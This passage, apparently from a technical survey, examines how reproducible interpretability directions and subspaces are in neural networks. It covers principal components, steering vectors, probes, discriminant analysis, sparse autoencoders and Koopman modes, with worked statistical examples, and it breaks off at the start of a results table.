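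At the middle layer, the first component also had a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with the difference between the Assistant's mean activation and the average role's. That is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but it allows an angle of up to 45 degrees, so the two directions are related but not interchangeable. This supports using the difference of means for other models, as the paper recommends.

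Lu and colleagues plot the variance explained by each component, which gives some idea of the gaps between eigenvalues, but they don't estimate how much the directions of the role components would change with another sample of characters. *Anchoring the Eigengap* (Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues, 2026) does account for sampling error, in networks that process images and brain scans. It counts a component as recoverable if its eigenvalue exceeds the error in the covariance matrix. This is too lenient for interpreting single components. With an error of 1, eigenvalues of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 would all pass, even though the error could rotate their eigenvectors into one another. The Davis–Kahan bound, which the paper also states, would reveal this problem because it depends on the eigengap.

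### How far directions move when the prompts change

Recent measurements of this kind mostly concern steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) computed differences of means for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and varied the number of pairs and the prompt format. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built vectors for toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B by averaging the directions of sparse autoencoder features, and repeated this with two draws of examples. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared contrast vectors obtained with different prompt cues and data sets.

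| Study | What changed | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Braun | 100 pairs instead of 500 | above 0.9 for most behaviours |
| *CircuitSteer* | draw of examples | 0.90 for toxicity, 0.97 for sycophancy |
| *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors* | data set | 0.72 to 0.91, with one unaligned exception |
| *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors* | cue, in Gemma-3 12B | 0.49 to 0.82, with one unaligned exception |
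| Braun | prompt format | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Braun's first figure looks better than it is, because the 100 pairs were among the 500 used for the reference. Let τ be the total variance of the differences divided by ‖m‖². If the pairs are independent, the cosine between the mean of n pairs and the mean of N pairs that include them is about

√((1 + τ/N) / (1 + τ/n))

and the cosine between the means of two separate samples of n pairs is about 1/(1 + τ/n). For a behaviour that only just reaches 0.9 in Braun's test, τ is about 31. Two separate samples of 100 pairs would then agree at only 0.76, and it would take about 600 pairs in each sample to reach 0.95. Behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs, because their individual differences pointed in more similar directions.

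The *CircuitSteer* vectors were more stable than the parts they were built from. For sycophancy, only 58 per cent of the feature-to-feature links found in either draw were found in both, yet the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Averaging over many features can cancel out changes in individual ones, so a stable average is weak evidence for an explanation that relies on particular features.

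The comparisons between cues and data sets are harder to interpret because the vectors come from different layers. The vectors for the three cues that agreed came from layers ranging from 12 to 41, while the vector for the one data set that disagreed with the rest came from layer 3. The disagreement might be due to the data or to the very early layer. Comparing all the vectors at one layer would help separate these explanations.

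Changing the prompt format had the widest range of effects. Some of Braun's formats ended with an answer already filled in, while others stopped just before the answer and relied on instructions or examples to bring out the behaviour. In two formats without a filled-in answer, the vector from ten pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. Yet vectors from different formats of this kind had cosine similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. Like the languages in Yoo and colleagues' study, each format seems to have its own reproducible direction, and resampling within one format would not reveal the difference between formats. Vectors from the same format may agree partly because its pairs repeat the same instructions or examples.

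## When is the subspace found by a probe reproducible?

Principal components depend only on variance, so they can miss the property an analyst cares about. Probes are trained on labels for that property, and researchers usually judge them by their accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy is evidence that the activations carry information about the label, but it is much weaker evidence about the probe's direction, because a probe with a different direction can be just as accurate.

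### From a classifier to a subspace

The most common probe, logistic regression, learns one weight vector per class and scores each class by the inner product of its weight vector with the activation vector. These weight vectors span the probe subspace. With two classes, only the difference between the two vectors affects the prediction, so the subspace is a line.

A single classifier rarely uses all the information about a label. In repeated projection, the analyst trains a classifier, removes its direction from every activation vector, trains another on what remains, and continues until accuracy falls to chance. The removed directions span the subspace.

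Linear discriminant analysis computes the subspace from two matrices. Let S_B be the covariance of the class means and S_W the average covariance within a class. The method looks for directions w that make the ratio of between-class to within-class variance as large as possible, which leads to the generalised eigenproblem

S_B w = λ S_W w

where λ is the ratio achieved along w. With C classes, at most C − 1 eigenvalues are above zero. Keith-Norambuena and Bekios-Calfa (2026), in *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants*, show that this limit can rise to the number of labels when one input can carry several. The eigenvectors are generally not perpendicular, so an analyst has to convert them to an orthonormal basis before computing principal angles.

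For two classes with means μ₊ and μ₋, the solution is

w ∝ S_W⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

As Braun notes, this direction matches the difference of means if the within-class variance is the same in every direction.

### Equal accuracy, perpendicular directions

Multiplying by S_W⁻¹ divides by the within-class variances, so it magnifies errors along directions in which the classes vary little. Correlated features create such directions. For example, two activation coordinates might have a correlation of 0.98 within each class. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for what the coordinates share and another for how they differ. The within-class variance might be 1 along the shared axis and 0.01 along the difference axis, with the class means 2 apart along the shared axis only. The best probe then gives both coordinates equal weight and, for Gaussian data, is right 84.1 per cent of the time.

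With 50 examples per class, sampling error also makes the class means differ along the difference axis, typically by √(2 × 0.01/50), or 0.02. The probe divides the difference along each axis by the variance along that axis. The error becomes 0.02/0.01 = 2 and the real difference becomes 2/1 = 2, so they affect the probe's direction equally. An error of +0.02 makes the probe use only the first coordinate, and an error of −0.02 makes it use only the second. These two probes are perpendicular, yet each classifies 84.0 per cent of examples correctly, and their scores have a correlation of 0.98 within each class. The same error would rotate the difference of means by only 0.6 degrees.

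Probes can be used to detect a property as long as their scores agree, even if their directions differ. Steering a model along a direction, or describing what the direction represents, requires the directions themselves to agree.

The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance, is 100 in this example. *On the trace ratio method and Fisher's discriminant analysis* (2022) says that when this number is high, small changes in S_W can greatly change a discriminant subspace. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to add a constant γ to every within-class variance. With γ = 0.1, the condition number falls to 10 and the error turns the probe by 6 degrees instead of 45. A very large γ gives the difference of means, so the reported direction depends partly on the analyst's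 choice of γ.

Reproducibility also depends on the number of dimensions. *Asymptotic Generalization Bound of Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Bian and Tao, 2012) shows that with N samples in D dimensions, where D is smaller than N, and well-separated classes, errors in S_W reduce the variance ratio λ by about a fraction D/N, whatever the true covariance. With 8,192 samples in 4,096 dimensions, λ falls by about half. In coordinates where the within-class variance is equal in every direction, the probe is then about 45 degrees from the ideal one, and probes from two separate samples have a cosine of about 0.5. Accuracy falls less sharply. If the ideal probe is right 99 per cent of the time, the paper's bound guarantees about 86 per cent accuracy for the estimated probe.

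Reducing the dimension first helps, as does shrinkage, which pulls the covariance estimate towards equal variances. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) estimates covariances only inside the probe subspace and applies shrinkage when there are fewer than ten samples per dimension.

### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

Huang proposed the Spectral Identifiability Principle as a test that an analyst could apply before trusting a probe. It uses the matrix Γ = E[hhᵀ] introduced earlier, whose top k eigenvectors span the candidate subspace U. Let Û be the estimate of U from n inputs, Δ the operator norm of the error in the estimate of Γ, and "gap" the difference between the kth and (k + 1)th eigenvalues of Γ. According to the principle, the probe is stable if Δ is smaller than the gap.

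The theorem behind the rule begins with a bound of the Davis–Kahan type on the largest principal angle between U and Û:

sin θ ≤ Δ / gap

It then turns this angle into a risk of changed predictions. Let f be the best linear classifier that uses only the coordinates in U, and let f̂ apply the same weights to the coordinates in Û. Huang assumes that no activation vector is longer than B, and that the share of inputs scoring within t of the decision boundary is at most a constant times t^κ. This margin assumption keeps small errors from changing many predictions at once. Up to a constant,

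P(f̂ ≠ f) ≤ B^κ · min(1, (Δ/gap)^κ)

When κ = 1, halving the error halves this limit. Δ shrinks in proportion to √(log d / n), so the required sample size, according to Huang, is on the order of log d / gap².

Huang tested the theory on synthetic data with n from 100 to 1,000, using Gaussian and heavy-tailed Student-t distributions for which Γ is known exactly. Every measured angle was within the bound. The risk changed sharply near n = 500, where the error was close to the gap. With Student-t data, the error fell more slowly, and clipping extreme values helped. The best cut-off for clipping lay between the 51st and 53rd percentiles across 100 random seeds. In the guide for real networks, however, Huang limits the search to between the 80th and 98th percentiles. None of the experiments used activations from a trained network.

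### Problems with the condition

As stated, the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient, although Huang describes it as sufficient but not necessary. The earlier example of equal noise in every coordinate shows that it is not necessary. Yu and colleagues' diagonal example shows that it is not sufficient, because the top eigenvector turns by 90 degrees even though the gap is 2 and the error is barely above 1. A guarantee requires the error to be below half the gap, which is also the boundary in a theorem about singular subspaces in *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026). The guarantee is still weak when the error is just below that boundary.

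The risk bound also doesn't account for the arbitrary choice of basis. If k = 1 and the software flips the sign of the eigenvector, U and Û are the same line, but f̂ gives the opposite answer on every input. Nearly equal eigenvalues within U cause the same problem by letting the coordinates rotate. Huang's proof bounds the rotation between the two bases by the angle between the subspaces, which is valid only if the bases have already been aligned. Retraining the classifier on the new coordinates avoids the problem.

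The short formula for the sample size, log d / gap², leaves out the variance of hhᵀ. In the earlier example, with a signal variance of 5 and a noise variance of 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the gap is 4 and the formula gives about 0.5 samples. The full bound in Huang's appendix includes the variance and requires about 490,000 samples for 95 per cent confidence that the error is at most half the gap. The short formula also depends on the units. Dividing every activation by ten makes the gap 100 times smaller and the formula's result 10,000 times larger, although the data contain the same information.

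The most serious problem for interpretation is that Γ does not depend on the labels. Shuffling them leaves the matrix, its gap and its error unchanged, so the test gives the same result for a sentiment probe as for a probe trained on random labels. Suppose activations have a variance of 10 along a topic direction. Along a perpendicular direction, two equally common classes have means of 0.9 and −0.9, and each has a variance of 0.09. The eigenvalues of Γ are then 10 and 0.9. With 1,000 inputs the error is only about 0.45, so the top eigenvector passes easily. But a probe restricted to that eigenvector performs at chance, while a probe along the other direction is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The risk bound still holds because it compares f̂ only with the best classifier inside U.

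Real concepts differ in how much variance they account for. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) found that discriminant analysis performed well on every grammatical and sound feature it was used to classify, and argues that only features tied to high-variance dimensions also form visible clusters. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased the source or language of documents from their embeddings and found that this helped most when the concept lay along dominant directions. The analyst therefore has to check whether the top eigenvectors of Γ contain the label direction.

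Huang's method for estimating the error is still useful. It splits the inputs in half, computes the second-moment matrix of each half, and takes half the operator norm of their difference. For independent samples, this estimate is on the same scale as the error in the matrix computed from all the inputs.

### What a label-aware test would measure

A test that used the labels would replace Γ with S_B and S_W. Whitening the activations with S_W turns the generalised eigenproblem into an ordinary one for the symmetric matrix

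S_W^(−1/2) S_B S_W^(−1/2)

Each eigenvalue now measures how well a direction separates the classes, so a gap between eigenvalues reflects a difference in class separation, not overall variance. If all C classes are equally far apart in these coordinates, the C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues are equal and only the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors is determined. The error to compare with the gap comes from estimating both the class means and S_W. Returning to the original coordinates can then magnify an error by up to the square root of the condition number of S_W.

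Directions in which both matrices have almost no variance need care, because the ratio of the variances is close to zero divided by zero. *Discriminative Features via Generalized Eigenvectors* (2013) handles this with a condition that compares the estimation errors with the Crawford number, which is small when such a direction exists.

Keith-Norambuena and Bekios-Calfa analyse the eigenvectors of S_B − S_W, which avoids dividing by S_W. Apart from constants, they limit the error in the subspace to

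k_max √(d log d / n) / gap

where k_max is the largest number of labels on one input and the gap belongs to the population version of S_B − S_W. The required sample size therefore grows with d log d, much faster than Huang's log d. They also prove a lower limit on the error that grows with d/n, so under their model no method can escape the dependence on dimension. Like Huang, they tested their results only on synthetic data.

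### How well do measured directions agree?

Studies often report how stable a probe's score or a subspace's dimension is, rather than how stable the direction or subspace itself is. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that a probe's score for separating the classes varied by less than 0.02 across random seeds in ten of eleven models. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) found that the dimension of a concept subspace stayed between 60 and 70 as the number of examples changed. Neither result shows that the same direction or subspace was found each time, because perpendicular probes can have equal scores and unrelated subspaces can have the same dimension. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) followed a fixed subspace through conversations. The share of the activations' squared length inside it stayed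 within 0.7 percentage points, but the separation between personas inside it declined in two of three models.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compared the reproducibility of directions with the accuracy of probes in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. Using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, they computed the difference of means separately on two halves of the data that shared no topics. Across four language models, the cosine between the two directions was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment above chance in every language. In the model with the lowest Yoruba cosine, 0.101, the Yoruba probe was 62.5 per cent accurate.

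Each half contained only about 30 pairs, so the low figures do not show that Yoruba sentiment lacks a direction. If the pairs are independent, the formula in the previous section implies that each half would need about 2,400 pairs for that Yoruba direction to reach a cosine of 0.9, compared with about 40 for the most consistent English direction.

Said and colleagues also trained logistic regression on each half. Its weights agreed less between halves than the differences of means did in all 23 comparisons, as the example of the correlated coordinates would suggest. High agreement also did not guarantee that a direction represented sentiment. In one layer of AfroLlama, the halves agreed at 0.943 on Yoruba, but the direction had a cosine of 0.997 with sentence length.

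*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) resampled its training data and recomputed two-dimensional subspaces for five categories of refusal, such as copyright and sexual content. It describes the results as "highly reproducible" because the overlaps across resamples were hundreds of times the random baseline of about 0.0005. The results look less favourable when these overlaps are compared with those between different categories.

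| Model | Same category, resampled data | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.332 |

The comparison is approximate because the figures for resampled data come from one layer, while those for different categories are averages over twelve. Still, in two of the three models, subspaces computed from resampled data for the same category overlapped by less than 0.5, the overlap between two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. In Mistral, recomputing a category's subspace changed it about as much as switching to another category. Similar caution applies to Nadaf's four-dimensional subspaces, because those for differences in topic overlapped across subject areas by 0.455, not far below the 0.513 for personas.

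A probe's direction can depend far more on the wording of the prompts than on the sample of tasks. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and wrapped all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first cosine is so high because the same task text appears on both sides of each subtraction and largely cancels, so even one task gave almost the full direction.

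These differences changed whether the probe score tended to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, it tended to rise for 21 of the 36 pairs and fall for the other 15. Two published studies had disagreed about this trend, and both results lie within the range Noël found. Testing more wordings would help answer the question, though testing more tasks would not settle it.

### Different methods, different subspaces

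The subspace can also depend on the estimation method. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five methods in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, including logistic regression, discriminant analysis and LEACE. LEACE erases a concept by whitening the activations, finding the directions that covary with the labels, and removing them. For each subspace, they measured how well a new classifier could predict the concept from the activations within the subspace, and how well another could predict it from the rest of the activations.

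In BERT, an early language model, logistic regression and LEACE each found a subspace that contained as much information about a person's gender as the full activations. Removing the LEACE subspace left almost none of this information, but removing the logistic regression subspace left much of it. The activations therefore held redundant copies of the information, and a classifier needed only some of them. Which subspace is described as the gender subspace would depend on the method used to find it.

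LEACE guarantees complete linear erasure only on the data used to fit it. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a speaker subspace in HuBERT, a speech model, from 40 people and found that it missed much of the information that distinguished 40 others. Estimating the subspace from the test speakers' own recordings gave nearly ideal results, while using 1,172 speakers with the same number of dimensions improved the results only slightly. Subspaces for speech sounds transferred much better because the same 39 sounds occurred in every data set. When the classes are themselves a sample, as speakers are, collecting more recordings of the same people is no substitute for sampling additional speakers.

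### Sparse autoencoders that learn subspaces

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labels for each concept, but they usually give each feature a single direction. A circle such as the months may therefore take many features, each covering a few months. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) instead groups directions so that those in the same group switch on or off together, which lets each group represent a whole subspace.

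Their theory assumes one feature whose vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in an m-dimensional subspace. The second moment of these vectors has m equal eigenvalues of t²/m, and the rest are zero, so the subspace is determined but its axes are arbitrary. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, if the penalty on group size is small enough, every optimal solution uses a single group that spans exactly this subspace. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature vector lies within ε of the estimated subspace if

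n ≥ 128 m² log(2d/δ) t²/ε²

For a circle in 4,096 dimensions, with ε a tenth of the radius and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 615,000 samples. But the model has no noise, so any two samples that are not on the same line through the origin span the plane exactly. We therefore learn little from the theorem about real activations, where noise and other features cause the difficulty.

In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi chose units that detected a family of words, such as weekdays, and tested whether those units also showed which member was present. Their groups of directions identified the member correctly 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for the best ordinary autoencoder with the same number of directions. In Mistral-7B, removing the month group's subspace from an activation cut the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent, while removing a random subspace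 had no measurable effect. The groups rebuilt activations slightly less well, and a written description predicted their activity less accurately. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not identify meaningful axes within it.

The GPT-2 scores are averages over three random seeds. The word-prediction scores varied little between seeds, but different seeds could reach the same score with different subspaces. Because the language model is the same in every run, an analyst could check this by matching groups between seeds and computing their overlap. Two random six-dimensional groups in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.008. Choosing the best match among 4,096 groups raises the overlap expected by chance, so a random baseline would need to repeat that search with random subspaces.

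## Can a direction be stable and still mean nothing?

More data, more seeds and a wide eigengap can show that an analysis will keep returning the same direction, but not why. Sometimes the reason is a general property of the method or the data, and the analysis would have given a similar result for any network.

### Waves from data that do not oscillate

Suppose a researcher records many quantities over time and treats each one's time course as a data vector. If the covariance between two moments depends only on how far apart they are, each row of the covariance matrix is nearly a shifted copy of the row above it, as in the matrix of months discussed earlier. Its eigenvectors are then close to sine waves. If the quantities also change slowly, the slow waves have the most variance and come first. This happens even if none of the recorded quantities oscillates.

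Neuroscientists call these patterns phantom oscillations. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a study by Shinn that found them in signals that were smooth or slightly shifted in time. It adds that smooth images produce similar wave-like components, so very different data sets can have similar components. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates principal components to Fourier waves in physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid.

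Small shifts produce the effect in a different way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but with slightly different delays because they come from different recording sessions. For a small shift τ,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t) + ½τ²z″(t)

The first component resembles the bell curve, the second resembles its slope, which is positive and then negative, and the third resembles its curvature. Together they look like waves of increasing frequency. If the shifts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds and the bell curve has a width of 100 milliseconds, the first eigenvalue of the uncentred data is about 24 times the second. A new set of neurons would therefore give almost the same second component, even though that component describes only the delays.

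### A random walk that resembles training

Researchers also apply PCA to snapshots of a network's parameters taken during training, to plot the path of the parameters in two or three dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same plot looks like for a random walk.

In a space with far more dimensions than steps, random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. If each has length 1, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is about the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. The matrix of these inner products is therefore almost the same for every random walk. After centring, its kth eigenvector over n steps is a cosine, and its share of the variance is fixed too:

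pattern k = cos(πkt/n), share of variance = 6/(π²k²)

The first component accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. Plotting the second against the first gives a smooth parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched these predictions very closely.

The first component is specific to this random walk, even though the wide gap between the first two eigenvalues makes it look trustworthy. A second random walk would produce a plot with the same shape, but its first component would be almost perpendicular to the first walk's. Splitting the recorded positions into odd and even steps would not reveal this, because each position is almost identical to the next and both halves would give nearly the same direction.

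Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50-v2, an image network, for 150,000 steps and recorded its parameters at the beginning, middle and end. The components had roughly the variances expected of a random walk, except that the first component's was larger, especially at the end. They attribute the difference to drift, a consistent movement in one direction. Over 1,500 steps, a constant drift only a twentieth as long as each random step would be enough to raise the first component's share of the variance from 61 to about 86 per cent. The first component can therefore reveal real drift, but a random walk would produce the curves in the later components anyway.

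A linear model trained on CIFAR-10 behaved more like a random walk that is pulled back towards a minimum. Such a walk soon stops spreading along steep directions but keeps spreading along flat ones. If the noise is equal in every direction, the top components of a long path therefore lie along the flattest directions, whereas the top Hessian eigenvectors lie along the steepest. Over the whole of training, a random walk with steadily shrinking steps produced plots like those of both models, so even a distorted parabola may show only that the learning steps became smaller.

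The same comparison applies to activations followed from layer to layer, because each layer of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream. According to *the purposeful drunkard*, an online essay, if a plot of these activations looks like a random walk, the analyst has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

### Can an embedding's helix be trusted?

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) considered this objection to their own results in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number had its own embedding, and the embeddings formed a helix in their top three principal components. Nuclei with similar numbers of protons and neutrons have similar properties, and this smoothness could have produced some of the pattern.

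The first of their two replies was that the components matter to the network. When they set all but the first few components at a layer to zero, the network kept most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that the network uses the subspace, but it doesn't answer the objection, because phantom components also hold most of the variance in smooth embeddings. Keeping them would preserve most of the accuracy too.

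The other reply was that the pattern has structure the artefact would not produce. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, with the slowest first. In the proton embeddings, the leading components also separated even numbers from odd ones. This is strong evidence against an artefact, because a pattern that alternates from one number to the next is the least smooth pattern possible, and smoothness would put it last. The even-odd split also has a known physical cause, since protons and neutrons bind more tightly in pairs.

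The evidence for the helix is weaker. The circular part of a true helix needs a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, like the pairs that symmetry produces. The first three phantom components have different frequencies, completing half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half, but together they also trace a smooth, twisting curve. Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, which makes a good fit less surprising. A better test would be to count full turns across all the embeddings, or to train the same network on an invented quantity that varies smoothly without repeating.

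They also stretched the fitted helix along its axis, which shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widened it, which sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. These results link the geometry to the network's output more directly than the variance does, though stretching any smooth curve of embeddings would probably change the predictions in some regular way.

### Eigenvectors depend on units

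A change of units can rotate the top eigenvector, as in an earlier example, and it can also swap the order of the components, even when the top component is stable both before and after the change. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 2 and 1, doubling the second coordinate raises its variance to 4, and the second axis replaces the first as the top component.

Hessian eigenvectors also depend on how the parameters are scaled. The loss ½(2x² + y²) curves most along x. If we rescale y by setting y = 2y′, the same loss becomes ½(2x² + 4y′²), which curves most along y′.

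Neural networks allow such changes without any change in what they compute. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by a and then by b, with a loss of ½(ab − 1)². Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b², with an eigenvector along (b, a). At a = b = 1, the eigenvalue is 2 and the eigenvector has equal components along a and b. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network gives the same outputs, but the eigenvalue is about 100 and the eigenvector lies within 0.6 degrees of the b axis. An analyst would conclude that both weights matter equally in the first case and that only b matters in the second.

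A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying any hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. However, this rescaling changes the Hessian, the gradient kernel and the activation covariance.

Some questions have one correct choice of units. Plain gradient descent takes its steps in the network's actual parameters, so the edge of stability depends on the Hessian in those coordinates. An optimiser that rescales each parameter needs a Hessian rescaled to match. No such rule sets the units for deciding which parameters or activations represent a concept.

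### High variance does not mean the network uses a direction

A direction can also have high variance at one layer and no effect on the next. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of x with two ReLU neurons. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the final layer adds the two. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the activations have these components:

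| Component | Direction | Share of variance | What it tracks | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 80% | x | none |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 20% | absolute value of x | output becomes constant |

A modest sample is enough to find the first component accurately because the eigenvalues differ by a factor of four. The component also has a clear interpretation, since it varies with the input, but the final layer doesn't use it at all.

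Critics of interpretability methods that examine each layer's activations in isolation generalise from cases like this. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which later layers use. Activations contain patterns from the data that the network may never use. For example, if two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, the curve will appear in the activations even if the network processes the two inputs separately. A method can also divide information differently from the network. A network might use colour and shape separately, while a method that looks for sparse features finds "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because only one of these is active at a time.

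Other researchers object that activations are a sensible place to start because they contain everything the network needs for its prediction. They also point out that a human-readable description is useful even if the network divides the information differently, since the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together reveal the effect of "red". Analysts can also examine how the activations affect the output. In the absolute-value network, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (1, 1), which identifies the second component.

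The critics reply that anyone who uses this last remedy concedes their point, because a gradient contains information about later layers that the activations lack. They are right that high variance alone doesn't show that the network uses a direction, but toy examples can't show how often high-variance directions go unused in practice. Some objectors note that weights alone are not enough either, because a computation's meaning depends on the network's inputs.

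### A spectrum that does not depend on units

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, looked for something in a language model that would not depend on the analyst's coordinates and would describe how information moves between layers. They follow the activation vector x at one token position and treat depth as time. At each layer, the vector receives an attention update u, which brings in information from other tokens, and then an update m from the layer's feed-forward network:

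x_next = x + u + m(x + u)

This rule is nonlinear. To make it approximately linear, Dhor and Chen describe x by a list Ψ(x) of N functions, a mixture of leading principal components and random waves, and fit the matrices A and B in

Ψ(x_next) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu

The eigenvectors of A are called Koopman modes because the idea comes from Koopman's theory of dynamical systems. Leaving aside the attention updates, each layer multiplies the part of Ψ(x) along a mode by that mode's eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of size 1 carries information forward unchanged, a smaller one makes it fade, and a complex one rotates it.

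Changing the coordinates of Ψ by an invertible matrix T turns a covariance matrix C into TCTᵀ, which usually has different eigenvalues, but turns A into TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The spectrum of A (its list of eigenvalues) therefore doesn't depend on the choice of units, but it does depend on which N functions the analyst chose. Even if applying a layer to any of these functions gives a combination of the same functions, as the theory assumes, functions with a different span can give different eigenvalues.

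### Where the eigengap matters and where it does not

A is not symmetric, so Weyl's inequality does not protect its eigenvalues. The relevant limits contain the condition number κ of the matrix of modes, which is 1 when the modes are perpendicular and large when some are nearly parallel. Let E be the error in A, and Δ the smallest distance between two of its eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen use

eigenvalue error ≤ (2N − 1)κ‖E‖

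eigenvector error ≤ 4κ²‖E‖/Δ

The first limit holds under the best one-to-one matching of estimated and true eigenvalues. With M samples, ‖E‖ shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/2). Both errors therefore shrink at the same rate, so quadrupling the data halves them. Dhor and Chen prove that no method can improve on this rate for the eigenvalues.

Only the eigenvector bound depends on the eigengap, as with symmetric matrices. The gap was about 0.003 in all three models studied. For GPT-2 small, the eigenvalue guarantee requires an estimated 10 million samples, and the eigenvector guarantee roughly 64 quadrillion. These are order-of-magnitude figures because the theory leaves a constant unknown, but the eigenvector guarantee is clearly impractical. When eigenvalues form clusters, a similar guarantee applies to the subspace spanned by each cluster's eigenvectors, and it depends on the distance between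 clusters instead of the gap between individual eigenvalues.

Nobody knows the true A for a real language model, so Dhor and Chen fitted A separately on two sets of documents and measured how the largest difference between matched eigenvalues shrank with more data. The table shows their results at a middle layer with N = 32, together with two other measurements.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
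|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of M (theory: −0.5) | −0.286 | −0.329 | −0.506 |
| Condition number of the modes | 78.7 | 38.2 | 494.7 |
| Change in spectrum under another treatment of attention, relative to the difference between halves | 6.8 times | 9.1 times | 5.2 times |

The spectrum became more reproducible in every model, but only Qwen matched the predicted rate. In GPT-2, ten times as much data roughly halved the difference, when it should have divided it by 3.2. Even in Qwen, the median difference shrank more slowly than predicted, with an exponent of −0.338 rather than −0.5. Dhor and Chen ruled out heavy tails and dependence within documents as general explanations, and suggest that most of their samples were too small for the theoretical rate to appear. GPT-2's exponent reached −0.504 when they used only eight functions.

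The last row of the table is a more serious problem for the claim that the spectrum belongs to the model. The theory treats the attention update as an external input, although the model computes it partly from the same activations. Removing the part of the update that the activations can predict changed the spectrum by several times the difference between halves. Both treatments can give reproducible spectra, but the spectra differ. A comparison of random seeds was also discouraging. The spectra of Pythia-160M networks that differed only in their starting values were all further apart than sampling error could explain, though usually closer than those of different model families.

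### Variance and transport across layers

Dhor and Chen also prove that principal components and Koopman modes can't be the same set of directions unless the modes are perpendicular. Principal components are perpendicular, and a matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one eigen-direction for each, so if every principal component were a mode, the modes would be perpendicular too. The measured condition numbers are all far above 1, so the modes aren't perpendicular and the two sets must differ. Dhor and Chen describe this as a separation between what an analyst can identify and what an analyst can read.

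The theorem supports less than that description suggests, because it requires only one principal component to differ from every mode. Dhor and Chen illustrate a large separation with the matrix

A = (0.9, c; 0, 0.5)

where the semicolon separates the rows. At c = 100, the condition number is about 500, close to Qwen's, and one principal component is 89.7 degrees from the nearest mode. But that is the component with the least variance. The top component lies within 0.04 degrees of a mode, so in this example the direction with the most variance is also one that carries information forward. The condition number also depends on the coordinates, unlike the spectrum. Using the modes themselves as axes would make them perpendicular, and the theorem would no longer apply.

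Dhor and Chen tested the modes on a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". They removed directions from the activations at layer 9 and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared over 4,096 prompts.

| Directions removed | Principal components | Koopman modes |
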